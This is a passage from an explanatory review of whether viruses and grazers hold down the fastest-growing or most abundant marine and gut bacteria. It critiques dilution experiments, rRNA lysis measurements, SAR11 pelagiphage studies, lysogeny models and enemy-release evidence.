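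The estimate for viruses is the less reliable of the two. Cells already infected at the start burst in every bottle, however dilute, so their deaths do not affect the slope. Cells infected during the experiment affect the slope only if they burst before the final count. Subtraction also assumes that grazers and viruses kill independently, but grazers eat infected cells and may eat free viruses too.

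### How errors can imitate the hypothesis

Growth and mortality are estimated from the same fitted line, so an error in one tends to produce an error in the other. Suppose every type of bacterium in a sample grows at 1.0 per day without enemies and loses 0.8 per day to them, which leaves a net growth rate of 0.2 in unfiltered water. Measurement error makes some fitted lines too steep and others too shallow, but all of them pass close to 0.2 in unfiltered water. A line that is too steep might give growth of 1.2 and mortality of 1.0, and one that is too shallow might give 0.8 and 0.6. A graph of the results would then show faster growers dying faster, even though every type has the same true growth and mortality.

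If the errors in each bottle are independent and equally large, the correlation between the errors in growth and in mortality is

*mean of the fractions / square root of the mean squared fraction.*

For bottles at 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent, this is 0.625/0.685, or about 0.91. Better measurements would make the errors small compared with any real differences between types, but would not change this number. A safer test estimates growth from separate bottles or by another method.

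In *Trade-Offs between Competitive Ability and Resistance to Top-Down Control in Marine Microbes* (2023), Yang, Chang and colleagues report six dilution experiments they ran between 2014 and 2016. When they diluted both grazers and viruses, faster-growing types had significantly higher mortality in all six experiments, with correlations of at least 0.47. When they diluted only grazers, they found the pattern in four. They estimated growth and mortality rates from the same dilution experiments, so shared errors may account for part of the correlation.

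This objection does not apply to the diversity measurements. After 12 hours, the bacteria in the bottles with fewer grazers and viruses were less evenly divided among types, as expected if these enemies had been holding back the fastest-multiplying types. Diluting only the grazers had no significant effect on evenness. The number of types fell in both treatments, but this is weaker evidence, because dilution leaves fewer cells in the bottle and can remove rare types that way. The evenness result supports the diversity claim and suggests that viruses matter more than grazers.

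Even if the correlation is real, the enemies may not have held the fast growers back much. In Yang and colleagues' combined analysis, each extra unit of growth was associated with only 0.14 units of extra mortality from grazers and viruses together. If growth and mortality are in the same units, as they are in the graphs, enemies cancelled about a seventh of a fast grower's advantage. The true effect could be larger, because twelve hours may be too short for much of the lysis to occur.

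The results for individual groups do not simply follow growth rate either. Enemies killed Vibrionales heavily, as expected for a group known for fast growth, but SAR86 was also highly susceptible even though it divided slowly off Helgoland.

### Two summers in Antarctica

Connors and colleagues avoided the problem of shared errors by estimating growth from genomes. Several three-letter codes in DNA can stand for the same amino acid, and fast-growing bacteria tend to use some of them more than others. The program gRodon uses this pattern to predict the shortest possible doubling time. The team ran 25 weekly dilution experiments near Palmer Station, on the Antarctic Peninsula, over the summers of 2022–23 and 2023–24. They estimated the mortality of each sequence variant (a distinct version of part of the 16S rRNA gene) and compared it with the predicted doubling time.

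The main cause of bacterial death changed during each summer. Algae bloomed by early January, and phages killed many bacteria in the next experiment. In February and March, grazers did most of the killing. Two episodes of heavy phage killing came just before the summer's highest virus counts, above 2 million per millilitre, as one would expect if bursting cells had released the viruses. One of them, in February 2023, did not follow a bloom.

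Losses also differed among fast growers. *Marinomonas*, an abundant type with a predicted doubling time of 1.6 hours, lost many cells to phages after the blooms. So did three less abundant types that also live with algae, with predicted doubling times between 1.9 and 4 hours. *Sulfitobacter*, which multiplied soon after the blooms, was more vulnerable to grazers. But many types with predicted doubling times under five hours had only moderate losses. *Pelagibacter*, a member of SAR11 with a predicted doubling time of nine hours, was the only slow grower with heavy losses.

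Connors and colleagues therefore argue for "kill select winners", the narrower claim that grazers and phages target some, but not all, fast-growing or abundant bacteria. *Marinomonas* was both fast-growing and common, so it supports both the growth claim and the abundance claim. *Pelagibacter*, one of the two most abundant types, also supports the abundance claim. The fast growers that escaped heavy losses count against a general growth claim. The experiments do not directly test the diversity claim. Diversity barely changed from month to month, but the team did not compare it with diversity in water without enemies.

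Some fast growers may have escaped for at least two reasons. The first, which Connors and colleagues suggest, is that a population may need to be large as well as fast-growing before phages kill much of it, which fits the idea of a threshold abundance. The second is that gRodon predicts how fast a type could grow, not how fast it was growing in that water. A type that can double in two hours may hardly grow at all without the right food, and kill-the-winner would not then predict heavy losses to phages. Lysogeny seems a less likely explanation, because a chemical that reactivates dormant viruses never significantly raised the virus count in weekly tests.

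#### What happens when one averages only the negative slopes

A negative slope means that bacteria grew less in less diluted water, as expected if enemies are killing them. But many slopes were positive. To compare types, Connors and colleagues took the unusual step of averaging each type's negative slopes separately from its positive ones, and treated the negative average as a measure of predation.

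An average of only the negative slopes is negative even for a type that no enemy kills. If the type's true slope is zero and measurement errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, about half of the measured slopes will be negative, and those will average about −0.16. If the standard deviation is 0.5, they will average about −0.4. Types that are hard to measure, such as rare ones represented by only a few DNA sequences, can therefore appear to suffer heavy predation.

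The method also ignores how often losses occurred. A type with one slope of −1 and 24 positive slopes gets the same negative average as a type with a slope of −1 in every experiment. Averaging all 25 slopes and reporting the uncertainty for each type would have avoided both problems. The team also plotted the positive averages, which offer a partial check because a type with large averages of both signs may have noisy data.

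In the usual dilution model, faster growth raises the whole line without changing its slope, so the slope should never be positive. This conflicts with Connors and colleagues' interpretation of the positive slopes as cases where growth outpaced predation. Apart from measurement error, the most likely explanation is that bacteria in the less diluted bottles had extra food, perhaps substances released by living algae and grazers. If so, the extra food would hide some of the mortality, especially in bacteria that depend on algae. Some of the fast growers that seemed to escape predation may therefore have had higher mortality than the slopes suggest.

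Measurement error is a less convincing explanation for *Pelagibacter* because *Pelagibacter* was so common, but the filter could have distorted the result. Its cells are very small, and some may pass through a 0.2-micrometre filter. The team sequenced only unfiltered water at the start, so these cells would look like faster growth in the more diluted bottles, and therefore like mortality in the less diluted ones. This could affect the series that diluted only grazers, but not the series with the finer filter.

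The results for *Marinomonas* are more convincing because they come from individual experiments after blooms in two summers rather than from the averages.

### RNA from burst cells

Dilution experiments keep bacteria in bottles, where they may behave differently than in the sea. Researchers can instead take a sample straight from the sea and look for RNA released by burst cells. Every bacterium contains many ribosomes, the structures that make proteins, and ribosomes contain RNA whose sequence identifies the type of cell. When a cell bursts, some of this RNA enters the water. Researchers filter out the intact cells, sequence the free RNA, and compare the amount from each type with the amount still inside living cells.

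In 2023, Zhong, Wirth and colleagues applied this method to ten seawater samples taken during and after an algal bloom, from the surface down to 265 metres. They detected lysis in about 15 per cent of nearly 17,000 types of microbe. *Extracellular rRNA provides a window on taxon-specific microbial cell lysis*, a summary of the work, reports that lysis was high in relatively rare types, such as those that grow quickly when food is plentiful, and often low in abundant ones such as SAR11. It concludes that rare species are probably rare because of high lysis.

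This supports the growth claim and counts against the abundance claim. The three-strain table at the start shows the same pattern, with the most abundant strain having the lowest risk per cell. The conclusion about why species are rare is less secure, because any estimate of lysis per cell divides the free RNA by some measure of cell number. If sampling error makes a type look too rare, it also makes its lysis look too high, so some link between rarity and lysis would appear by chance.

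The method has other possible biases:

- Fast-growing cells tend to contain more ribosomes, so each one may leave more RNA when it bursts. Off Helgoland, the ribosome content of SAR11 cells roughly doubled as their division rate rose.

- Viruses are not the only cause of free RNA. *Ribosomes in the sea*, a conference abstract from 2016, reports tests on two kinds of marine bacteria, in which cells that killed themselves also released ribosomes. Cells eaten by grazers did not, and the grazers could consume free ribosomes. For larger cells such as algae, Endo, Yamagishi and colleagues (2025), in *Extracellular rRNA Profiling Reveals the Sinking and Cell Lysis Dynamics*, also list messy feeding and mechanical stress as causes of death that release cell contents.

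- Free RNA breaks down. If it disappears quickly, a sample with little RNA may come from water where many cells are bursting.

Kikuya, Tomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Viral Lysis in Microalgae Using Cell‐Free rRNA*, dealt with the last problem in laboratory cultures of two marine algae. They added a known amount of bacterial ribosomes to each flask and measured how fast their RNA disappeared. If a fraction *k* breaks down per day, then for short intervals:

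*RNA released per day = change in free RNA per day + k × free RNA present*

After this correction, the RNA released per cell rose up to 46-fold in infected cultures of one alga and up to 302-fold in the other. So the method clearly detects viral lysis, but estimating the number of dead cells from the RNA is harder. In the second alga, *Heterosigma akashiwo*, infected cultures eventually contained 3.6 to 7.3 times as much ribosomal RNA per cell as healthy ones, so a cell that burst late in the infection might be counted as several.

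In the other alga, the diatom *Chaetoceros tenuissimus*, lysis peaked before the population began to decline, because cells were still dividing faster than they were dying. A researcher who started looking for viruses only after numbers fell would have missed the peak.

### How well defended is SAR11?

Researchers have argued most about SAR11, which makes up 20 to 50 per cent of the drifting microbial cells in the oceans. If SAR11 grows slowly and is well defended against viruses, as Suttle suspected, then the claim that viruses hold down the most abundant microbes fails for the most abundant marine bacteria. The claim that viruses hold down the fastest-growing microbes could still be true.

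In 2013, Zhao and colleagues described abundant viruses that infect SAR11. DNA surveys have since suggested that these viruses, called pelagiphages, are the most common phages in the ocean. SAR11 is therefore not immune, but each cell may still be at low risk. Like the phage of the Slow strain in the three-strain table, pelagiphages could be numerous while killing only a small share of their hosts. They may also limit each SAR11 strain even though the group as a whole is abundant. Several studies had found little sign that pelagiphages were killing many of their hosts.

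#### Counting infected cells

In *Globally occurring pelagiphage infections create ribosome-deprived cells*, Brüwer, Sidhu and colleagues (2024) were the first to count infected SAR11 cells in seawater. They used one fluorescent probe that binds to SAR11 ribosomes and others that bind to the genes of three common pelagiphages. Cells that glow in both colours are infected SAR11 cells. In cultures infected with a related phage that the probes should not detect, fewer than 0.1 per cent of cells gave a false signal.

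The team examined 67 samples taken over 133 days from the 2020 bloom off Helgoland. The share of SAR11 cells that were infected peaked at 9 per cent in late March and 19 per cent in early May, and was otherwise close to the detection limit. The outbreaks coincided with falls in SAR11 numbers. In one of these, numbers fell by about 90 per cent in five days while the cells were still dividing rapidly. Other common bacteria did not crash with SAR11, which suggests a specialised enemy rather than grazers that eat everything.

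The infections may not account for all the deaths, however. A fall of 90 per cent in five days means that deaths exceeded divisions by 0.46 per day. Brüwer and colleagues give a division rate of about 1.9 per day, so the death rate must have been about 2.4 per day. The rate of death from lysis is roughly

*infected share of cells / time for which an infection is visible, in days.*

With 19 per cent of cells infected, lysis could produce a death rate of 2.4 per day only if each infection were visible for about two hours. If each were visible for a day, the death rate from lysis would be only about 0.2 per day.

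The count of infected cells is too low, though, because many cells contained phage genes but no detectable ribosomes. The team calls these cells zombies and thinks the phage probably breaks down the ribosomes to get material for its own DNA. There were about 42,000 zombies per millilitre around the start of May, when SAR11 numbers fell to about 70,000. If we count the zombies as infected SAR11 cells, roughly half of all SAR11 cells were infected at the low point. Lysis could then explain the deaths if infections were visible for about five hours. Phages that the probes do not detect could add to the total. Grazers probably also killed some of the cells, since Brüwer and colleagues had attributed most of the mortality during the same bloom to grazing.

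Zombie cells might also explain part of the low lysis that Zhong's team found in SAR11. If an infected cell has already lost most of its ribosomal RNA, it releases little when it bursts. The RNA method would then underestimate lysis in SAR11 compared with bacteria whose ribosomes last until the cell bursts. Timing could also matter, since ten samples might easily miss a short outbreak.

In samples from research cruises, an average of 1.3 per cent of microbial cells were infected in the Pacific, 2.9 per cent in the Atlantic and 3.3 per cent in the Southern Ocean. These figures exclude zombies, which made up another 5.1, 2.5 and 4.3 per cent of all microbial cells, respectively. If SAR11 accounted for a third of the cells in the Pacific samples, there was about one zombie for every seven ordinary SAR11 cells.

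Across samples, the infected share was higher where more SAR11 cells were dividing, which supports the growth claim. Off Helgoland, SAR11 at times divided about as fast as *Bacteroidetes*, a group known for rapid growth during blooms, which casts doubt on the description of SAR11 as slow-growing. If *Pelagibacter* in Antarctica was growing close to its maximum rate while potentially faster types were short of food, its heavy losses there may be less of an exception than its predicted doubling time suggests.

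The evidence for the abundance claim is mixed. The larger outbreak followed a peak in SAR11 numbers, and Brüwer and colleagues attribute the crash to the population reaching a critical density. But SAR11 is abundant in much of the ocean, and most samples contained few infected cells, so abundance alone does not seem to be enough to cause an outbreak. The bloom provides little support for the diversity claim. The same SAR11 populations dominated throughout, so the outbreaks do not seem to have replaced the leading strains, at least as far as the DNA data could distinguish them.

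#### Sorting new viruses from old ones

An infected cell does not always release new viruses. Alvarez-Sanchez, Martinez-Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Illuminating the newly produced viruses within the virosphere*, looked for new viruses directly. They added a modified amino acid to coastal water from the Pacific and the Mediterranean and kept it for five days. Any cell that was making protein built the amino acid into its own proteins and into the shells of any viruses growing inside it. The team attached a fluorescent dye to the amino acid, sorted the glowing particles from the dark ones, and sequenced both.

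In a cluster related to one of the ocean's most abundant pelagiphages, 79 per cent of the viruses were new. This confirms that pelagiphages were killing SAR11 cells, although the cluster contained only 17 genome fragments. But a high share of new particles does not by itself indicate an outbreak, because even an ordinary phage population would consist mainly of new particles after five days. If it lost and replaced 1.3 per cent of its particles per hour, 79 per cent would be new by then. Fuhrman and Schwalbach describe faster decay for marine viruses, at a few per cent per hour.

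Comparing groups of viruses is more useful. A cluster that probably infects Flavobacteriales bacteria was 83 per cent new, and one that included phages of the methylotroph OM43 was 66 per cent new. By the same calculation, the first replaced about 1.5 per cent of its particles per hour and the second about 0.9 per cent. Flavobacteriales were also 15 times more common among cells making protein than among inactive cells. Alvarez-Sanchez and colleagues take this combination as a sign of kill-the-winner dynamics, but note that they sampled at only one time.

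Viral DNA was also concentrated in active cells. In the Pacific sample, it made up about 77 per cent of the longer genome fragments from active cells but only 2.4 per cent of those from inactive cells. This seems to support the growth claim, but infection itself could make a cell look active, because a virus makes its host produce large amounts of viral protein. Counts of new viruses, like total phage counts, do not measure each host cell's risk.

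### What long time series show

Some of the longest sampling records show a steadier pattern than we would expect from kill-the-winner dynamics. If phages cut down one winner after another, hosts should rise and fall over a long series of samples, with each host's phage peaking shortly afterwards.

Dart, Fuhrman and Ahlgren (2023), in *Diverse Marine T4-like Cyanophage Communities Are Primarily Comprised of Low-Abundance Species*, sampled the phages of *Prochlorococcus* and *Synechococcus* monthly for five years in the San Pedro Channel off California. They found thousands of phage species, most of which never reached 2 per cent of the phages. Of the species they found as free viruses, about 40 per cent returned seasonally and about 40 per cent were present in at least 85 per cent of samples. The hosts were also predictable, with one variety of *Synechococcus* dominating its spring peak and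 one variety of *Prochlorococcus* dominating in winter.

In the north-western Sargasso Sea, researchers took samples at least monthly from 2000 to 2009. Virus numbers peaked at depths of 60 to 100 metres each summer and broadly followed those of *Prochlorococcus*. The ratio of viruses to *Prochlorococcus* stayed very steady while the water was stratified, whereas the predator–prey cycles calculated earlier would make it swing.

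These records are evidence against whole groups of bacteria regularly booming and crashing, but they do not rule out turnover among strains. If a hundred strains rise and fall at different times, the total number of bacteria and the overall ratio of viruses to hosts can both stay nearly constant. Dart and colleagues point out that earlier studies found cycling mainly among species or strains, while larger groups remained fairly stable.

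Dart and colleagues found that their phage data could explain up to 32 per cent of the variation in the host community. This link is substantial, but it would appear whether phages controlled their hosts or merely became common wherever their hosts did. The researchers consider their results consistent with both the kill-the-winner hypothesis and the Bank model, in which most phages remain rare until a suitable host becomes common. The two ideas are compatible, so this agreement does little to test either.

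Free viruses also reflect past infections, because they come from cells that have already burst. When Dart and colleagues looked for phage genes in material containing whole cells, about half the species appeared in fewer than 15 per cent of samples. Infections may therefore be more irregular than free viruses indicate, although rare infections are also easy to miss.

Monthly sampling is too infrequent to tell a stable strain from a succession of short-lived winners. Off Helgoland, SAR11 numbers fell by about 90 per cent in five days, and the share of infected cells was high only during two short periods in more than four months. A monthly programme would have taken four or five samples in that time and could easily have missed both periods. To tell the two patterns apart, researchers would need to sample every day or two and follow individual strains together with their phages.

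## Finding out why some abundant populations are not cut down

Some populations stay abundant for months or years although they are surrounded by viruses that infect them. In a steady state, each phage particle replaces itself once, on average, before it breaks down, however dense the hosts are. So if a host holds steady at 60 times its phage's threshold, the average contact must produce only a sixtieth of the phages that the threshold formula assumes.

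A population can stay abundant because it resists its enemies, though resistance usually slows its growth, or because its enemies multiply slowly and may already be killing as fast as they can. It can also escape because its viruses lie dormant, cannot reach it, or do more harm to its rivals, because grazers eat the infected cells, or because its enemies live somewhere else. The explanation matters because some of this protection is temporary. A sheltered population is safe only while it stays in its shelter, and a newcomer is safe only until its enemies arrive.

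### Viruses that join the host instead of killing it

Temperate phages can either burst a host cell or lie dormant in it, a state called lysogeny. *Piggyback-the-Winner in host-associated microbial communities* explains that a dormant phage partly protects its host by making proteins that stop closely related phages from infecting the same cell.

Some viruses can lie dormant inside their hosts, a state called lysogeny. Knowles, Silveira and colleagues (2016), in *Lytic to temperate switching of viral communities*, proposed that viruses do this more often when hosts are dense and growing well, because a dormant virus multiplies whenever its host does. They called this "piggyback the winner". It is nearly the reverse of the older view, in which lysogeny helps a phage survive when hosts are scarce, because a free particle will probably break down before it meets a host.

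Knowles and colleagues' main evidence is that viruses increase less than proportionally with their hosts. In 223 samples from Pacific and Atlantic coral reefs, the ratio of viruses to microbes fell from about 25 where microbes were scarce to 2 where they were most abundant. The overall trend was gentler than these extremes suggest, with about four times as many viruses for ten times as many microbes. Published counts also showed a less-than-proportional rise in eight of 11 kinds of environment. Viral DNA from 24 reefs was consistent with this, since genes that temperate phages use to enter and leave a host's genome were more common where microbes were denser. The researchers also found more genes for harming larger cells there, and suggest that dormant viruses may help their hosts survive grazers.

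#### The dispute over the ratios

*Lysis, lysogeny and virus–microbe ratios* (Weitz, Beckett and colleagues, 2017) challenges the proposed link between more lysogeny, less lysis and falling virus–microbe ratios. In their 2016 preprint, they concluded more bluntly that neither the model nor the reef DNA supports such a link.

In their model, Knowles and colleagues represented lysogeny as a lower output of viruses per infection, but anything else that lowered the output would also reduce the ratio. Their comparison shows that the model of Thingstad and colleagues, in which slow-growing resistant strains come to dominate, predicts a similar curve without any lysogeny. Knowles and colleagues argue against resistance as the explanation because genes for CRISPR, an immune system that stores fragments of viral DNA, were no more common in dense communities. This evidence is weak because bacteria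 often become resistant by changing the surface molecule that a phage attaches to, which a count of CRISPR genes would miss.

The statistics are also open to question. Weitz and colleagues cite the statistician Edward Simpson, who showed that a trend in pooled data can disappear or reverse within the groups that make up the data. The reef DNA seems vulnerable to this. Viruses from the low-density Atlantic reefs grouped separately from the Pacific ones, so a difference between the two oceans could look like an effect of density. Knowles and colleagues report the rise in temperate genes only at the 90 per cent confidence level.

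Errors in the microbe counts could also have flattened the trend, because overcounting a sample's microbes makes it seem to have too few viruses for its density, and undercounting them makes it seem to have too many. Such errors probably explain little of the reef result, where densities varied about sixtyfold, but they could matter more in environments with a narrower range of densities.

Knowles and his colleague Forest Rohwer defended the model in a published reply. A related dispute followed over DNA surveys of the open sea. Critics urged caution about inferring how viruses live from correlations in their abundance, and Coutinho, Silveira and colleagues (2019) responded.

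#### Density or room to grow?

A later version of the model, in *Distinguishing Lytic and Temperate Infection Dynamics in the Environment* (2025), is easier to test because it makes a definite prediction about host numbers. It multiplies the production of phages by H/C, where H is host density and C is the density that the resources can support. Leaving out the small correction for the phage lost in each infection, this gives:

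*Change in phages per hour = mβHV × (H/C) − δV*

Setting the change to zero gives

*H = √(C × δ/(mβ)).*

The host therefore settles at the geometric mean of the resource limit and the ordinary threshold. In the earlier chemostat example, these were 400 million and about 19 million cells per litre, so the host would settle at roughly 87 million. Raising the resource limit a hundredfold would raise host numbers tenfold, whereas under ordinary phage control it would not change them.

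This version suppresses the phages when hosts are far below the resource limit and allows more lysis as they become crowded. It can agree with the 2016 proposal, which sounds like the opposite, if what matters is how far the hosts are below that limit. A polluted reef with five million microbes per millilitre may have more food to spare than clear ocean water with half a million. *Lytic/Lysogenic Transition as a Life-History Switch* similarly derives a switch to lysogeny from faster microbial growth rather than from density itself.

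Like the original model, the 2025 equations contain no dormant infections. Each infection still kills its host, as lysis would, but releases fewer phages, whereas a cell that acquired a dormant phage would survive and divide. The equations can therefore reproduce a low ratio, but they don't show that lysogeny caused it.

Some field evidence still supports the older view. Ashy and Agustí (2020), in *Low Host Abundance and High Temperature Determine Switching from Lytic to Lysogenic*, linked lysogeny to scarce hosts and warm water in a nutrient-rich lagoon on the Red Sea.

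#### A bloom in coastal water

Chen, Ma and colleagues followed a bloom from beginning to end in *Viral Regulation on Bacterial Community Impacted by Lysis-Lysogeny Switch* (2019). They filtered water from Xiamen Bay in China to reduce grazers, then kept it in the dark for eight days. They measured lysogeny by adding mitomycin C, which reactivates dormant viruses, to subsamples and counting the extra viruses that appeared.

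Bacteria more than tripled in the first day. The production of viruses from dormant infections also tripled, while lytic production stayed the same. By the second day, lytic production had risen 4.7-fold and the bloom was shrinking. Diversity fell during the bloom and then recovered. Chen and colleagues conclude that the viruses first lay dormant inside the bacteria that were thriving and later killed them.

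Dividing their figures by the number of bacteria gives a different impression:

| Time | Bacteria per ml | Viruses from dormant infections, per 1,000 bacteria per hour | Viruses from ordinary lysis, per 1,000 bacteria per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 950,000 | 22 | 19 |
| 24 hours | 3,330,000 | 20 | 5 |

Dormant infections increased because there were more bacteria, and the number per bacterium did not rise. Lysis per bacterium fell by about three quarters. Chen and colleagues think this was because cells with dormant viruses were immune. They may be right, but the delay before phages catch up with a fast-growing host would have the same effect.

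Lysis also cannot explain most of the decline. Between 24 and 36 hours, the water lost about 930,000 bacteria per millilitre. With a burst size of 40, lysis of that many cells would have released 37 million viruses per millilitre, but the virus count stayed near three million and rose only afterwards, by about 1.4 million. Grazers small enough to pass through the three-micrometre filter seem a more likely cause. The experiment had only two bottles per treatment. A second treatment, with mitomycin C in the bottles throughout, is hard to interpret because the chemical may itself slow bacterial growth.

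#### Sediment and the gut

Ji, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal turnover of viral biodiversity and functional potential in intertidal wetlands*, sequenced DNA from mudflats near Qingdao in China every two months from August to June. Where hosts were most abundant, viruses levelled off or declined relative to them, and the share of viruses capable of lysogeny rose. However, some groups of bacteria showed opposite trends. Some of the rise in lysogenic viruses would also be expected without any change in the viruses' behaviour, because the team extracted all the DNA in the sediment, including that of dormant viruses inside cells, which multiply with their hosts.

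The human gut is a more striking case because it is so crowded with bacteria. *Gut phages and their interactions with bacterial and mammalian hosts* (Godsil, Ritz and colleagues, 2025) gives a ratio of about one virus per bacterium, against 3 to 161 in the oceans. The ratio hardly changes even when bacteria bloom after a meal. With a burst size of 40 and phage decay of 3 per cent an hour, the earlier formula implies that phages burst only about 2 per cent of the bacteria a day. Gut phages may have a different burst size and decay rate, but lysis seems to be less common in the gut than in seawater.

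Most gut phages are not necessarily dormant. CrAssphages, which are among the most common and persistent, apparently cannot insert themselves into a host's chromosome. When one crAssphage is grown with its host, *Bacteroides intestinalis*, it settles at less than one phage per bacterium and does not reduce the host population. Some crAssphages may persist inside the cell as separate loops of DNA, or burst only a small fraction of the cells they infect. Their hosts also keep switching between surface coats, so some cells are always hard to infect.

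A lot of killing can also happen while the ratio stays steady. Godsil and colleagues describe a study that used the viral fragments stored in CRISPR genes as a record of past infections. When bacteria acquired a fragment from a phage, that phage declined sharply but didn't die out. Such contests between individual strains and phages would barely affect the overall ratio.

Recognising lysogeny therefore requires looking inside the abundant cells. If lysogeny explains their success, a larger share of them should carry dormant viruses than when the same type was rare. Related phages should also fail to infect these cells but infect otherwise identical cells that lack the dormant virus. Even then, the cells may escape only temporarily, because damage to them can reactivate the virus. People with inflammatory bowel disease tend to have more free temperate phages and fewer of the bacteria those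 phages infect, although it is unclear whether the phages cause the disease or the disease reactivates the phages.

### Shelter from the virus

A population may carry no dormant virus and still survive because phages cannot reach most of its cells. Mitarai and colleagues explain the survival of *E. coli* colonies with more than about 100,000 cells as a race between the inside and the surface. Suppose a colony is a ball of radius R whose cells grow at a rate r, and phages eat into it to a depth v every hour. Growth adds (4/3)πR³r to its volume per hour and lysis removes 4πR²v, so the colony survives if

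*R > 3v/r.*

A ball of 100,000 cells, each with a volume of one cubic micrometre, has a radius of about 29 micrometres. If its cells grow at 1 per hour, growth just replaces the losses when phages destroy a layer about ten micrometres deep every hour. Doubling the growth rate would halve the critical radius and cut the critical number of cells to an eighth. Fast-growing colonies therefore need fewer cells to outgrow the killing and reach that size sooner, which is the opposite of what kill-the-winner predicts. The advantage is probably smaller in practice, because phages also multiply faster in fast-growing cells and food runs short in the middle of a large colony.

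Clumping also makes each cell less likely to come into contact with a phage. Drifting particles hit an object at a rate roughly proportional to its width, and a clump of 1,000 cells is about ten times as wide as one cell. The clump is therefore hit about ten times as often as a single cell, or a hundredth as often per member. After one successful infection, however, the new phages have plenty of neighbours to infect. If the first hit comes later, it is much less dangerous because the clump has had time to grow.

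Bacteria in biofilms can also block phages physically. Mitarai and colleagues describe mature *E. coli* biofilms that kept growing under attack by the phage T7 because the cells had made a mesh of protein fibres that trapped the phages.

It is less certain that the mucus lining the gut protects bacteria from phages. Godsil and colleagues report that macaques had about a tenth as many viral genomes in the mucosa as in the gut contents, and that mice that had swallowed phages had about a thousandth as many infectious phages in the mucus as in the gut contents. But bacteria are also much rarer in the mucus, so phages may be scarce there because they have few hosts, not because the mucus keeps them out. Some phages bind to mucus and help to clear invading bacteria from it. One proposal is that phages mostly lie dormant in their hosts in the crowded centre of the gut but mostly kill them in the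 mucus, which would make the mucus a poor refuge.

The most direct test is to break up the population and mix the surviving cells in a flask with the same phages. The cells will die if only shelter was protecting them, whereas resistant cells will survive. In an experiment on detached cherry leaves, the surviving bacteria that Papp‐Rupar and colleagues tested were still susceptible, which is consistent with shelter. Open water usually has little to hide behind, so shelter is a less likely explanation for free-floating cells such as SAR11.

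### A virus that harms rivals more

When two competing strains share a phage, one strain can sustain the phage that eliminates the other, as in the earlier example of eliminating the winner. A moderately susceptible strain may therefore become abundant because its virus removes a competitor.

In *From kill the winner to eliminate the winner in open phage-bacteria systems*, Marantos, Mitarai and Sneppen (2022) examined how often this might happen. Their simulated community begins with one strain of bacteria. New bacteria and phages, with random growth rates and infectivities, then arrive one at a time, each after the community has settled. A new phage always infects whichever strain has no phage yet, and infects each other strain with a fixed probability. Whenever a slower strain replaced the fastest one, the two shared a phage.

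For a rare fast strain to die out in the presence of a slow one, two conditions must hold. The slow strain must be common and susceptible enough to sustain the phage. The fast strain must also be so much easier to infect that its extra growth cannot make up for its extra deaths:

*infectivity in fast / infectivity in slow > spare growth of fast / spare growth of slow*

Spare growth is the growth that remains after grazing, at the food level the slow strain leaves. In the earlier example, the fast species had twice the spare growth of the slow one, so it would have died out if it had been slightly more than twice as easy to infect.

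Fast growth is still an advantage in this model. With one host per phage, the communities contained about 20 times as many strains growing at 90 per cent of the maximum rate as at 30 per cent (calculated from the published curve). When each phage had a 5 per cent chance of infecting each additional strain, the ratio fell to between eight and nine, so a few shared phages help slow growers considerably. But in about 90 per cent of the stable communities, each phage still had one main host and each host one main phage, much as in the ordinary kill-the-winner model.

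Nobody has shown that this explains the abundance of a natural population, and random infectivities may exaggerate how often a slow strain has the right phage. A related effect has better evidence. Godsil and colleagues report that in populations carrying a dormant phage, about 1 per cent of the cells release it at any time. The released phages cannot multiply in the rest of the population, which is immune, but they kill close relatives that lack the phage.

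To test for a shared enemy, researchers could expose the abundant strain's rarer competitors to its phages. If the phages are keeping out a faster-growing competitor, that competitor should be able to invade only when the phages are absent. A survey that measured only the abundant strain's risk of death would miss this effect, because it would not count deaths among the competitors.

### Grazers that eat infected cells

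Grazers can raise a phage's threshold by eating infected cells before they burst. In the model by Miki and Yamamura, the size of this effect depends on the latent period, the time between infection and lysis. If grazers eat infected and healthy cells alike at a rate g, and the latent period averages L, then

*share of infected cells eaten = gL / (1 + gL).*

In the standard case, the grazing rate g is about 0.34 per day. Grazers then eat 1.4 per cent of infected cells if the latent period is an hour, and 25 per cent if it is a day. Losing a quarter of its infections raises a phage's threshold by about a third, so fewer species can coexist.

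Extra nutrients make the effect much stronger because they support more grazers. A tenfold increase in nutrients reduced the number of common bacterial species in the model from 59 to 11 when the latent period was a day, but hardly changed it when the latent period was an hour or less. Grazers also eat free viruses, at about 3 to 5 per cent of the rate at which they eat bacteria, but this made little difference.

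These results come from a model, though Miki and Yamamura cite several experiments in which viruses disappeared faster when grazers were present. The effect may also give the winners little protection. Phages tend to burst fast-growing cells sooner, which leaves grazers less time to eat the infected cells, so slow growers with long infections probably benefit most.

If grazers are protecting a population in this way, removing them should increase the number of viruses per bacterium, especially in nutrient-rich water. Knowles and colleagues partly tested this in their reef study by growing bacteria in water from Palmyra, a remote Pacific atoll, and from Mission Bay in California, after filtering out the grazers. Viruses still rose less than proportionally as bacteria became denser, so grazers eating infected cells cannot be the only reason for low ratios.

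### Newcomers that left their enemies behind

These explanations all assume that the enemy is present. A species that people carry to another continent may arrive without its specialist enemies, and the enemy-release hypothesis proposes that this is why some introduced species become so abundant. The threshold described earlier hasn't changed for the introduced species, but no specialist enemy is there to hold the population to it.

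Mitchell and Power (2003), in *Release of invasive plants from fungal and viral pathogens*, compared the recorded diseases of 473 European plant species that had become established in the United States. On average, 84 per cent fewer fungi and 24 per cent fewer viruses infected each species there than in Europe. Species that had escaped more of their pathogens were more widely listed as harmful weeds. This suggests that escaping pathogens contributes to a plant's success, although other differences between the species could explain part of the link.

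A count of missing enemies can overstate how much a plant gains from escaping them. A list for all of Europe includes diseases that never infected the few founding plants, which perhaps came from a single district. Botanists may also have looked less carefully for a weed's diseases in its new home. And if one fungus did most of the damage in Europe, losing the others would make little difference.

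Later reviews found that introduced species commonly lose enemies, but that it is much less certain whether this helps them succeed. In *Is invasion success explained by the enemy release hypothesis?*, Colautti, Ricciardi and colleagues (2004) distinguished two kinds of comparison. Studies that compared a species at home and abroad usually found fewer enemies abroad, but studies that compared introduced species with their native neighbours often failed to find that the introduced species suffered less. The second comparison matters more for competition, because a plant gains no advantage over its neighbours if they suffer no more from enemies than it does.

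Liu and Stiling (2006), in *Testing the enemy release hypothesis*, combined studies of plant-eating insects. They found that introduced plants had fewer kinds of insect feeding on them than in their native range, and that specialists made up a disproportionate share of the loss. Introduced plants also suffered less damage than related natives. But there were too few studies to conclude how insects affected the growth of whole plant populations. We therefore cannot say in what share of invasions enemy release was the main cause. Many introduced species also lost enemies without ever becoming abundant, so release alone predicts success poorly.

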